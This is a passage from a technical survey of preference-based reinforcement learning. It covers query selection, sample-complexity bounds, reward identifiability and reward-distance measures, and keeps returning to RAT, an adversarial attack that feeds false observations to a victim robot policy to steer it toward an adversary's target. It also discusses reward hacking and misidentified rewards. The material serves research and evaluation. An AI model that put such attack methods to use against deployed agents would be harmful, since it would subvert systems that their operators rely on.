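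We can see how much an answer would teach the learner by treating the three networks as equally likely descriptions of the judge. If the judge picks the first segment of pair A, Bayes' rule multiplies each network's weight by the probability it gave to that answer. After rescaling to sum to one, the weights change from a third each to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. If the judge picks the second segment, they become 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. For pair B, the networks gave every answer the same probability, so their weights stay at a third each whatever the judge chooses.

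The expected gain in bits is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For pair A this is $1 - (0.469 + 1 + 0.469)/3 = 0.35$ bits, and for pair B it is $1 - 1 = 0$. A rule based only on the average prediction can't distinguish the two pairs, because $H(\bar p)$ is 1 bit for both.

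The zero for pair B depends on one of the three networks being right. If all three share a mistake, the judge's answer to pair B could help correct it, but a rule based on disagreement would never select that pair.

### Asking about current behaviour

In practice, choosing pairs by disagreement often works only slightly better than choosing them at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross a ten-by-ten square to a goal, and recorded which segments each method selected. Both methods often picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels for those segments may improve the learned reward there, but they give little help with the agent's current behaviour.

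Hu and colleagues' remedy, query-policy alignment (QPA), draws questions at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half of the experience used to update the critic from those trajectories. When they instead drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer on walking and running tasks, the agents learned less from the same number of labels.

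The advantage doesn't carry over reliably to robot arms. Ni and colleagues ran QPA on six Meta-World tasks, where it averaged 53% success, the same as PEBBLE. Compared with PEBBLE, it raised success on Handle Press from 42% to 80% but lowered it on Window Close from 60% to 26%. The drop may occur because an arm that has drifted away from the window leaves no recent clips worth judging, which is less likely in locomotion tasks.

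### Choosing clips with different movements

SENIOR, Ni and colleagues' own method, selects pairs by how the robot's hand moves. It samples pairs at random and keeps the 30% with the most motion, measured by how widely the hand's positions spread within each segment. It then finds the main axis of movement in each segment and prioritises pairs whose axes differ. The judge is therefore unlikely to see a clip of an arm hovering in one place, even if the reward networks' predictions about it differ.

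SENIOR also changes what the robot explores. It gives a bonus for hand positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the robot's own experience:

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\text{preference}}(p)}{\hat f_{\text{experience}}(p)}.$$

If two positions each have a density of 0.4 in the preference data but densities of 0.1 and 0.8 in the robot's experience, their ratios are 4 and 0.5. The algorithm rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and gradually reduces the bonus during training. On Door Lock, the robot was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps. Either change alone improved on MRN, one of the two base methods, and both together worked best.

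An adversary would need to check how SENIOR handles stillness and opposite movements. It would tend to reject clips in which the hand hardly moves, even when keeping still is the target. It may also fail to distinguish opposite tasks, because it measures direction by principal axis, and opening and closing a window have the same axis. Unless the code also records which way the hand moved along that axis, SENIOR can't reliably identify the two tasks as a contrast, and that is the pair an adversary most needs.

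### Getting more from the same labels

SURF (Park et al., 2022) made extra training data instead of choosing better questions. It used the reward model's predictions on unlabelled pairs as additional labels, called pseudo-labels. It also cropped labelled segments into shorter ones that kept the original label.

Pseudo-labels add no new information about the judge. They can make the reward more consistent across similar clips, but they can also reinforce its mistakes. Cropping can remove the behaviour that earned a segment its label. Suppose the judge preferred a 50-step segment because the window closed in its last five steps. A 40-step crop can start at any of 11 positions, and six of those crops leave out the closing entirely but are still labelled as better.

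Hu and colleagues also used cropping in QPA, with 20 crops for each labelled pair, and found that it helped on most tasks. They dropped the pseudo-labels, and QPA still did better than SURF on all six of their walking, running and standing tasks.

### Exploring with several agents or with a plan

All these methods train a single agent, whose clips become more alike as it improves. PB², from Driss and colleagues, trains three agents, and the judge compares clips from different ones. One agent, the anchor, is trained only on the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus when a separate network can identify which agent visited a state, provided they collect at least 90% of the anchor's learned reward. In the navigation tests, the bonus rises by about 0.5 when the probability the network assigns to the correct agent rises from 1/3, which is chance, to 0.9.

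UBP2, from Nabail and colleagues, explores by planning. It learns a model of the environment, predicts the results of many action sequences, and scores each one by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose one plan has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, and another has 4.5 and 3. If uncertainty has a weight of 0.5, the scores are 5.5 and 6, so the robot tries the second, more uncertain plan. UBP2 chooses its questions similarly, favouring pairs that combine a high predicted reward with an uncertain one. In the paper's tests on difficult arm tasks, this worked better than choosing by disagreement or entropy.

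The table compares versions with and without some of these changes. Both versions in each row used the same number of labels. Higher values in the table are better.

| Change | Test | Source | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA instead of PEBBLE | Six arm tasks, success | Ni and colleagues | 53% | 53% |
| SENIOR added to PEBBLE | Six arm tasks, success | Ni and colleagues | 53% | 86% |
| PB²'s diversity bonus | Navigation, 4 labels, return | Driss and colleagues | −321 | −211 |
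| PB²'s diversity bonus | Navigation, 10 labels, return | Driss and colleagues | −116 | −127 |
| PB²'s diversity bonus | Maze, 8 labels, return | Driss and colleagues | 30 | 19 |
| PB²'s diversity bonus | Maze, 20 labels, return | Driss and colleagues | 107 | 146 |
| UBP2's choice of questions | Ten arm tasks, success averaged over training | Nabail and colleagues | 69% | 76% |

The version of PB² without the bonus still had several agents, each with its own reward network. The bonus helped in navigation when labels were scarcest, but in the maze it helped only when there were more labels. The results are averages over five runs that varied a great deal, so the small differences mean little.

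In UBP2, removing the bonus for uncertainty about how the environment responds lowered average success by 6.3 percentage points, while removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered it by only 0.6. For these tasks, finding out what the arm could do seems to have mattered more than exploring where the reward was uncertain.

Most of these results show better performance from the same number of labels, rather than how many labels a method saves. SENIOR's test on Door Lock, where 250 labels were as effective as 1,000 or more, is closer to what a tester with a limited budget wants to know.

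### How fast does the error shrink?

Theory gives clearer answers when the reward is linear. Suppose each state and action has $d$ known features, such as the distance from the hand to the handle, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

The learner has to estimate only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. For each comparison, let $x$ be the total features of the first clip minus those of the second. The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is then $\theta\cdot x$, so fitting $\theta$ is ordinary logistic regression.

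Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error of the estimate $\hat\theta$. With high probability,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top V (\hat\theta-\theta) \le \beta^2, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Apart from constants and logarithms, $\beta^2$ grows like $\kappa d$, where $\kappa$ is larger when the judge's answers are more predictable. Dividing both sides by $n$ gives

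$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)\big)^2 \le \frac{\beta^2}{n} \approx \frac{\kappa d}{n}.$$

The left side is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences for the labelled pairs, so the typical error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Random mistakes in the answers average out as the number of labels $n$ grows, but each of the $d$ weights adds some error. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many to keep the error the same.

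### Coverage matters as much as quantity

That average covers only the pairs that the judge has labelled. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the error can be as large as

$$|z\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta)| \le \beta\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

Suppose the features are "the hand is near the handle" and "the window is closed", and $\lambda = 1$. The judge labels 1,000 pairs whose clips differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The square root is then $1/\sqrt{1001} \approx 0.03$ for another such pair, but 1 for a pair that differs only in whether the window is closed. Another 1,000 labels of the first kind would leave the second value at 1. Ten labels for pairs that differ in the second feature would reduce it to $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$.

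Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use $V$ to choose which pairs the judge labels. Their algorithm collects a batch of unlabelled pairs and selects those that most increase the determinant of $V$, a standard rule called D-optimal design. In the example, an extra pair of the familiar kind would raise the determinant from 1,001 to 1,002, while a pair that differs only in the window would raise it to 2,002. The algorithm stops selecting pairs once the determinant reaches the value it would have had if the judge had labelled every pair in the batch once. The selection doesn't depend on the labels within a batch, so the judge can label the selected pairs in any order or share them with other judges.

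### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove two kinds of result for an agent that gathers its own clips. They assume that the reward is linear in known, bounded features, that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that the agent has a reinforcement-learning procedure that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward.

Their algorithm explores by randomising the reward. It draws a random $\theta$, with more variation in the directions that the labels have left uncertain, and trains a policy on it. The judge then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. A version designed purely for exploration produces a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward after a number of rounds of order

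$$\frac{\kappa d^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. Each round uses one comparison. The cost rises with $d^3$, because the agent must discover informative trajectories as well as estimate $\theta$, and because random exploration is less efficient than an ideal search that would be too slow to compute. If the number of features doubles, the bound rises eightfold.

The version with D-optimal design has a guarantee on regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. Over $T$ rounds, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$. In a simulated pole-balancing task where a program answered the questions, this version earned the highest reward of the three tested and asked far fewer questions. However, this task is much easier than moving a window with a robot arm.

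*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) considers a learner that has only a fixed set of recordings. "Adversarial" refers to a game inside the paper's algorithm, APPO, not to an attack. One player looks for rewards that stay close to the reward fitted to the labels but make the current policy look poor relative to the recordings. The other improves the policy under those rewards. This discourages the policy from relying on behaviour that the recordings hardly cover.

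The guarantee doesn't require a linear reward. It does require the chosen classes of functions to contain the true reward, the true rules of the environment and every value function the algorithm might need. The recordings must also cover the best policy's trajectories, in the sense that

$$\frac{\text{probability of the trajectory under the best policy}}{\text{probability of the trajectory in the recordings}} \le C$$

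for every trajectory. With enough unlabelled recordings as well, the number of labels needed is then of order

$$\frac{C^2\kappa^2 H\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the episode length and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions.

$C$ can be very large. If the best policy must choose correctly at ten decisive steps, and the robot in the recordings chooses correctly half the time at each, $C$ is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With 20 such steps, it exceeds a million.

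Kang and Oh also tested a practical version on recordings of eight Meta-World tasks. Its average success rate was 54% with 500 labels and 56% with 1,000. Another algorithm, using the true reward, trained a policy that averaged 86%, so the recordings contained enough information to do much better. Doubling the number of randomly chosen pairs evidently did little to reduce that difference.

UBP2 has a guarantee too, but Nabail and colleagues' bound counts episodes of interaction, not labels.

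### Is there a minimum?

Counting gives one minimum. If each comparison has three possible answers, $n$ comparisons can distinguish at most $3^n$ targets. Picking one target from a list of 1,000 therefore takes at least seven comparisons, because $3^6$ is 729. But a reward network isn't limited to a fixed list of targets, and nobody knows how many meaningfully different rewards it can represent on a robot task.

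Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cite a formal lower bound for learning from preferences, published by Sekhari and co-authors in 2023. In the worst case, keeping regret to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds takes a number of questions proportional to $T$. Average regret per round is then about $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. No method of choosing questions can avoid this in every environment, but a good method can do much better in favourable ones.

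Kang and Oh cite a lower bound by Zhan and co-authors showing that, when the recordings are fixed, they must cover whole trajectories. If a learner can see the reward at every step, recordings that cover the individual steps are enough. Preference labels reflect only total reward, so good steps scattered across different recordings may not be enough.

These bounds don't predict whether a neural network needs 250 or 7,000 labels to learn to lock a door. Lower bounds describe the hardest cases, and a particular task may be much easier. Upper bounds omit constants and depend on quantities that are unknown or extremely large. For example, a typical reward network for Meta-World has around 100,000 weights. If each weight counted as a feature, the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rule would imply at least 100,000 labels for even a rough estimate, yet SENIOR learned Door Lock with 250.

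The factor $\kappa$ is also a problem because it grows rapidly with the largest possible reward gap between two clips. It is about 150 for a gap of 5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. A 50-step clip with step rewards between −1 and 1 allows a gap of 100, which makes $\kappa$ about $10^{43}$. $C$ is also hard to use, because calculating it requires the best policy, which the algorithm is meant to find.

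Scripted teachers also break the theory's assumption that the judge makes random mistakes. If only one threshold were unknown, ten well-chosen questions answered without mistakes could narrow its range about a thousandfold, because each answer could halve the range. Averaging ten noisy answers to the same question reduces the random error only by a factor of about three.

### What if the victim never shows the target?

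The coverage problem is especially relevant to an adversary, because it wants behaviour that the victim learned not to show. If no stored clip shows a window closing, every pair resembles the first 1,000 in the example above. Disagreement and D-optimal design can only choose among existing clips. SENIOR's bonus also depends on positions already in the preference data, so it can guide the arm back to the handle but not to a place the arm has never been.

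Exploration therefore has to come before choosing questions carefully. PEBBLE's initial exploration phase may be enough for a window, and RAT's intention policy can continue the search because it controls the robot directly. For rarer behaviour, PB²'s extra agents or UBP2's planning would probably help more than a better rule for choosing questions. The adversary could also start from a rough demonstration. Ibarz and co-authors, whom Hu and colleagues cite, began training with imitation so that the first clips were good enough for people to compare.

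QPA's focus on recent clips could suit RAT well once the target behaviour begins to appear. RAT's recent episodes contain both the positions that the manipulated victim reaches and the intention policy's attempts to continue from them, and the learned reward has to be accurate for both. Hu and colleagues say that adding QPA to methods like PEBBLE, which RAT builds on, takes about 20 lines of code. UBP2 would be harder to add because the adversary would also have to learn a model of the environment.

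None of the papers on these six methods tests them on an adversary's target behaviour. Their experiments use ordinary tasks in which the agent controls its own body, so it isn't known whether the methods would still reduce the number of comparisons when the learned behaviour has to guide a victim by means of false observations. A direct test would be to run RAT on Door Lock with 250 labels, once with its usual questions and once with SENIOR's, and compare the attack success rates.

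## How close is a learned target to the ground-truth reward?

Where a ground-truth reward exists, a tester can compare the learned reward with it. "Close" could mean that the two rewards give similar numbers, rank behaviour in the same order, or lead to the same policy. An attack success rate doesn't measure how well the learned reward matches what the adversary wanted, because it depends on the whole process, from the labels to the manipulated victim.

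Suppose a robot arm can leave a window closed, half closed or open, and the adversary wants it closed. The table compares three possible learned rewards with the true one.

| Reward | Closed | Half closed | Open | Similar numbers? | Same ranking? | Same best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 10 | 9 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Ten times too large | 100 | 90 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong order below the top | 10 | 0 | 9 | No | No | Yes |
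| Small errors | 9 | 9.5 | 0 | Yes | No | No |

The reward with small errors has the most accurate numbers, but it is the only one that leads the arm to the wrong outcome.

An adversary mainly needs the right policy, but how the learned reward ranks the other outcomes can matter too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose learned reward correctly identifies the best of three states but swaps the other two. The agent behaves well until it can't reach the best state, and then goes to the worst one. This could easily happen in an attack, because the adversary may have no false observation within its budget that makes the victim close the window fully. The adversary would then want the window half closed, but the learned reward with the wrong order scores an open window higher.

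Scale can also matter in RAT, because soft actor-critic balances reward against randomness. If the temperature is 1 and the only choice is whether to close the window fully or halfway, full closing has a probability of 73% under the true reward and more than 99.99% under the reward that is ten times too large. The adversary trains to match these probabilities, so changing the scale changes what it imitates. Haarnoja and colleagues' algorithm can adjust the temperature automatically, which would cancel much of this effect.

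### What do the labels leave open?

Some differences between rewards never show up in the labels, however many the judge gives. The true reward is identifiable if data could in principle single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of data, including comparisons, leave undetermined about the reward.

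#### A constant added to every step

Labels for segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, because it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model.

The constant can still reverse what the agent does. Knox and colleagues show this with a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose the agent can either reach the goal in 5 steps or loiter for 100.

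| Reward and episode length | Goes to the goal | Loiters | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, episode ends at the goal | −5 | −100 | Goal |
| 2 added per step, episode ends at the goal | +5 | +100 | Loiter |
| −1 per step until the goal, then 0, always 100 steps | −5 | −100 | Goal |
| 2 added per step, always 100 steps | +195 | +100 | Goal |

When the episode ends at the goal, the added constant rewards the agent for staying away from it. If every episode instead lasts 100 steps, the constant adds 200 to both totals and doesn't change which choice is better. Knox and colleagues found this problem had dramatic effects in their own experiments, and suspect it is partly why researchers so often use fixed-length episodes.

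RAT's algorithm uses a fixed episode length, so its robot-arm results probably don't have this problem. The two-legged walker results are more doubtful, because in the standard simulation the episode ends when the robot falls. If the learned reward were negative at most steps, the intention policy could increase its total reward by falling quickly, even if the judge had always preferred clips of the robot dancing.

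#### Labels without mistakes

RAT's scripted teacher always picks the better segment, so its choices show which segment is better but not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between the segments grows, so with enough repeated comparisons the share of mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise determine the reward for every possible step exactly, whereas comparisons without mistakes always leave its scale undetermined. Their result for noisy comparisons assumes unlimited labels, mistakes that follow the noise model exactly, and segments of any length. Without segments of different lengths, the same constant could be added to every step's reward without changing the comparisons. Comparing a single step with an empty segment, for example, shows whether the step's reward is positive.

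In some tasks, even error-free labels don't determine the best policy. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that gives 11 half the time and −10 otherwise. The gamble averages 0.5, so the agent should take it. If winning gave 9 instead, the gamble would average −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a judge who always prefers the outcome with the higher reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the labels are the same.

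Segments that are too short can cause the same problem even when nothing depends on chance. Suppose an agent can take a one-step shortcut with a reward of −10 or a two-step detour with a reward of −4 per step, and the judge compares only single steps. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the shortcut would be better, but the judge would still prefer either step of the detour to the shortcut. Knox and colleagues show how to construct such a task for any segment length, using a detour one step longer than the segment.

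Comparisons of varied segments narrow the range of possible rewards further. If a segment with 30 steps of pushing is preferred to one with 10 steps of gripping, and all other steps are worth nothing, then a step of gripping must be worth less than three times a step of pushing. RAT's segments mix many activities, so its labels probably determine relative rewards fairly well in the situations the segments cover. They determine much less about situations that no segment shows.

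### How good is RAT's evidence?

Bai and colleagues report one direct check of the learned reward. Four plots compare it with the ground-truth reward over time for two relocation and opposite-task scenarios, and they conclude that the two rewards align well. They don't report a correlation or an average error.

Both rewards are normalised, so the plots can show only whether they rise and fall together. The behaviour also comes from a policy that RAT had already optimised. In a successful run, the arm approaches the object and moves it towards the target, so the true reward will usually rise. A learned reward that favoured moving left would also rise if the target were on the left.

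The plots therefore suggest that the learned reward has roughly the right shape in states the policy visited. They can't show whether it scores other states too highly. A better check would include behaviour from the undisturbed victim, a half-trained adversary and an agent acting at random. This would be easy in Meta-World, where code can calculate the true reward for any of this behaviour.

#### What do the oracle baselines show?

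Bai and colleagues also ran SA-RL and PA-AD as oracle baselines, which use the ground-truth reward instead of a learned one. The table shows the paper's success rates averaged over the eight targets in each scenario.

| Attack | Relocation, learned reward | Relocation, true reward | Opposite task, learned reward | Opposite task, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 13% | 63% | 14% | 24% |
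| PA-AD | 1% | 1% | 26% | 23% |
| RAT | 85% | not reported | 91% | not reported |

RAT reaches 85% with a learned reward and SA-RL reaches 63% with the true one, but this doesn't show that the learned reward is as good as the true one. RAT also has an intention policy, a handover during training and a weighting function, and any of these could make up for a worse reward. Bai and colleagues report no test of RAT with the ground-truth reward, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of the reward.

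The true reward helped SA-RL a lot on relocation but much less on opposite tasks, and it didn't help PA-AD at all. SA-RL's large improvement suggests that its learned reward was poor. RAT's learned reward may have been much better, because its labels came from different clips.

In the missing test, a perfect reward could have raised RAT's average success rate by at most 15 points for relocation and 9 for opposite tasks, because success rates can't exceed 100%. The learned targets were therefore good enough for most of these attacks. This doesn't show that they were close to the true reward, because an attack succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its goal, and many different rewards would lead to that result.

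On one relocation target, Window Close, SA-RL with the true reward succeeded in 99% of episodes and RAT in 72.5%, with the same perturbation budget. False observations that make the victim close the window must therefore exist, so the victim's limits don't explain RAT's lower success rate. The cause could be RAT's learned reward or the way it trains the adversary.

It also isn't entirely clear which true reward the baselines used. The main text describes it as the reward for the target task, but the appendix describes it as the victim's reward. Training an adversary on the victim's reward with its sign reversed would produce an untargeted attack, a much less useful comparison. The main text is probably right, at least for relocation, because SA-RL moved the drawer to within 5 cm of the adversary's chosen position in every episode. That would be surprising if it were trained only to make the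 victim fail.

RAT's convergence theorems cover the training of the adversary and the weighting function but take the intention policy and its critic as given, so they don't show whether the learned target is right. If the learned reward favoured opening the window when the adversary wanted it closed, the theorems could still hold, and the adversary would learn the wrong target.

### Can a reward fit the labels and still mislead the policy?

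A simple way to test a learned reward is to hold out some comparisons from training and measure how often the reward predicts the judge's answers to them. This catches a network that has only memorised its labels, but a reward can pass the test and still produce terrible behaviour.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The last two columns show each policy's score under the learned reward.

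| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned reward earned by its own policy | Learned reward earned by the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the problem was the learned reward, not the training of the policy. In all three tasks, the better policy scored lower on the learned reward than the policy trained on it. If the problem had been that reinforcement learning failed to find good behaviour, the better policy would have scored higher.

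Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth. The robot therefore learned to bring the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

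In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast, partly because the network's inputs included the joints' angles and speeds, which had no role in the true reward. Removing these inputs improved the policy drastically and accuracy slightly. But accuracy was generally a poor guide to policy quality, and some rewards with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

This is an example of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning. Another example in the paper is the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent trained on it can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

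The feeding robot's error could also occur with RAT's relocation targets. Suppose the adversary wants a drawer half open, and every clip shows the drawer approaching that position from the closed side. The learned reward might then be highest when the drawer is fully open. Comparisons that include a drawer opened too far would correct this.

RAT should be less vulnerable than the robots in these experiments, because it collects comparisons during training, while Tien and colleagues collected all of theirs in advance. If RAT's intention policy opens the drawer too far, later clips can show the mistake and the judge can prefer clips without it, as long as labels remain and the algorithm chooses the clips that show it.

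#### Overestimated rewards

An error that makes a bad action look good usually does more harm than one that makes it look worse, because the policy is trained to maximize the learned reward. Suppose an arm can close a window in three ways whose true rewards are 10, 9 and 6, and whose learned rewards are 9, 9 and 11. The average error is 2, but the policy chooses the third way, which has the lowest true reward.

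*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for agents that learn from fixed recordings. In the paper's example, two recorded routes pass through the same middle state. The learned reward for the last step of one route is 3, but the true reward is 2. That single error causes the agent to join the start of one route to the end of the other, even though a complete recorded route from the same starting point is better.

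Tu and colleagues therefore keep the policy close to recorded trajectories with high total reward, especially early in training, and gradually give more weight to a critic that can combine parts of different trajectories. They report better results than other methods on public datasets. RAT needs this protection less at first because it can find overestimated rewards by trying the actions and asking for more labels. Once its labels run out, it has the same problem with overestimated rewards.

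### Can the rewards be compared directly?

Testing a learned reward by training a policy on it takes time, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A distance measure avoids both problems by comparing the reward functions directly. It has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy, such as scale.

It should also ignore potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for moving to certain states and takes the bonus back when it leaves:

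$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is the potential. If $\Phi$ is higher near the window handle, the arm gains reward by approaching the handle and loses reward by moving away. Over an endless episode, these gains and losses cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that researchers therefore use pseudometrics, which are distances that can be zero even when two functions differ.

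#### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes any shaping from each reward:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards, and converts it into a distance:

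$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\|r\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

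Here $\|r\|_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1, and is large if the sample contains too few of the transitions that the best policies make. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 1$ and a typical reward of 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 160 at a distance of 0.1. This guarantees very little, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to only 100 after discounting. To guarantee a loss below 10, the distance must be about 0.006 or less. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, however, EPIC predicted how well policies trained on different rewards would perform.

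EPIC ignores a constant added to the reward at every step, so a tester shouldn't rely on it where episodes can end early. EPIC also has to evaluate the learned reward on random combinations of states and actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that some of these combinations lie outside the reward's training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

#### STARC

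*STARC* (2023) presents a broader family of distance measures and proves that no measure built like EPIC is "sound". Roughly, a small distance under such a measure doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst returns possible in the environment.

The problem can arise when the sample includes impossible transitions. Suppose two rewards give opposite values of +1 and −1 to every transition the robot can make, but agree on values of +100 and −100 for impossible ones. If half the sample consists of impossible transitions, the correlation is 0.9998 and the distance, before any adjustment for shaping, is only 0.01, even though the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour.

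STARC's measures avoid this by accounting for how the environment responds to each action, which the tester must know or estimate. RAT's learned reward depends only on the current state and action, so impossible jumps can't distort the comparison in quite this way, but a sample full of states the robot can't reach could have a similar effect. A sensible sample for RAT would combine states from the intention policy, the manipulated victim and random behaviour. Bai and colleagues don't report an EPIC or STARC distance.

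### Can the reward train a new policy?

Another test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and measure how much true reward the new agent earns. The original agent's success isn't enough to validate the final learned reward, because that agent trained while the reward was changing and may have benefited from earlier versions.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on the simulated cheetah. They varied how long the original agent trained between batches of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of labels the same. More training improved the original agent, but new agents trained on the final learned reward did worse.

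The researchers think the labels from the longer runs came mostly from behaviour that was already good, so the learned reward could distinguish good running from slightly better running but gave poor guidance to an agent that had just started training. They didn't find a significant effect of this kind in simpler tasks with few states, so it may not be universal.

Using several reward networks helped in one of those simpler tasks, where the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original agents spent little time in the other room, and a single network sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. Some new agents trained on one network earned almost nothing. Every new agent trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original one. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so the difference appeared only when new agents were trained. RAT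 uses three networks, which may give it some protection against such errors.

A failure in this test might not matter for a RAT attack, because the adversary uses the intention policy trained alongside the reward and doesn't need another if that policy works. But a tester who wants to reuse the reward with a different robot, or in an attack such as SA-RL, should retrain first.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a method that uses preferences to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used to correct the reward. A tester should therefore try several training lengths, since a reward that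 works for a short run may fail when the agent has more time to exploit errors in the reward.

Retraining can also miss mistakes in the ranking. An agent that reaches the best state will pass the test even if the reward has all the other states in the wrong order. Testing the agent from unusual starting positions, or with the best state blocked, would reveal more of these mistakes.

Targets such as the cheetah's push-up may have no ground-truth reward for these tests. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a much larger set of human judgements. If the stand-in had an EPIC distance of 0.05 from the true reward, and RAT's reward had a distance of 0.1 from the stand-in, RAT's reward would be at most 0.15 from the true one. But without the true reward, nobody can measure the 0.05. The tester could instead learn several rewards from different data, using different methods, and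 check whether they agree. They could still share a mistake if all the clips had the same gap.

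## What changes when people rather than scripts give the judgements?

In the tests where Bai and colleagues measured RAT's success rates, a scripted teacher made the comparisons using a reward that Meta-World's designers had already written. Their project website says that RAT makes robot arms "perform the behaviors that humans desire", but these tests show only that it can recover a target that someone has already coded. The main reason to use comparisons is to convey a target that nobody has coded, and the tests don't show whether a person can do that.

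Researchers have good reasons to start with a scripted judge. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark from much of the team behind PEBBLE, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that human judges are too slow for testing many algorithms, and that a known reward lets researchers measure exactly how well the agent did. A script that answers perfectly also makes failures easier to trace, because if RAT failed, Bai and colleagues could attribute the failure to the method rather than the judge. But Lee and colleagues also call testing only with perfect teachers unrealistic.

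A scripted teacher also detects smaller differences than a person can. If one segment brings the hand a millimetre nearer to the handle, the script picks that segment, whereas a person would probably call the two equal. Some of RAT's 9,000 labels on a relocation target may therefore reflect distinctions that no viewer could have made.

The cheetah's push-up and the walker's one-legged dance come closer to the intended use. Bai and colleagues describe these behaviours as aligned with human preferences, but on the project website they don't say where the labels came from or how many there were. No standard reward exists for a 90-degree push-up, so people may well have judged the clips. Even if they did, pictures alone can't show how well they conveyed what they wanted.

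### Simulating an imperfect judge

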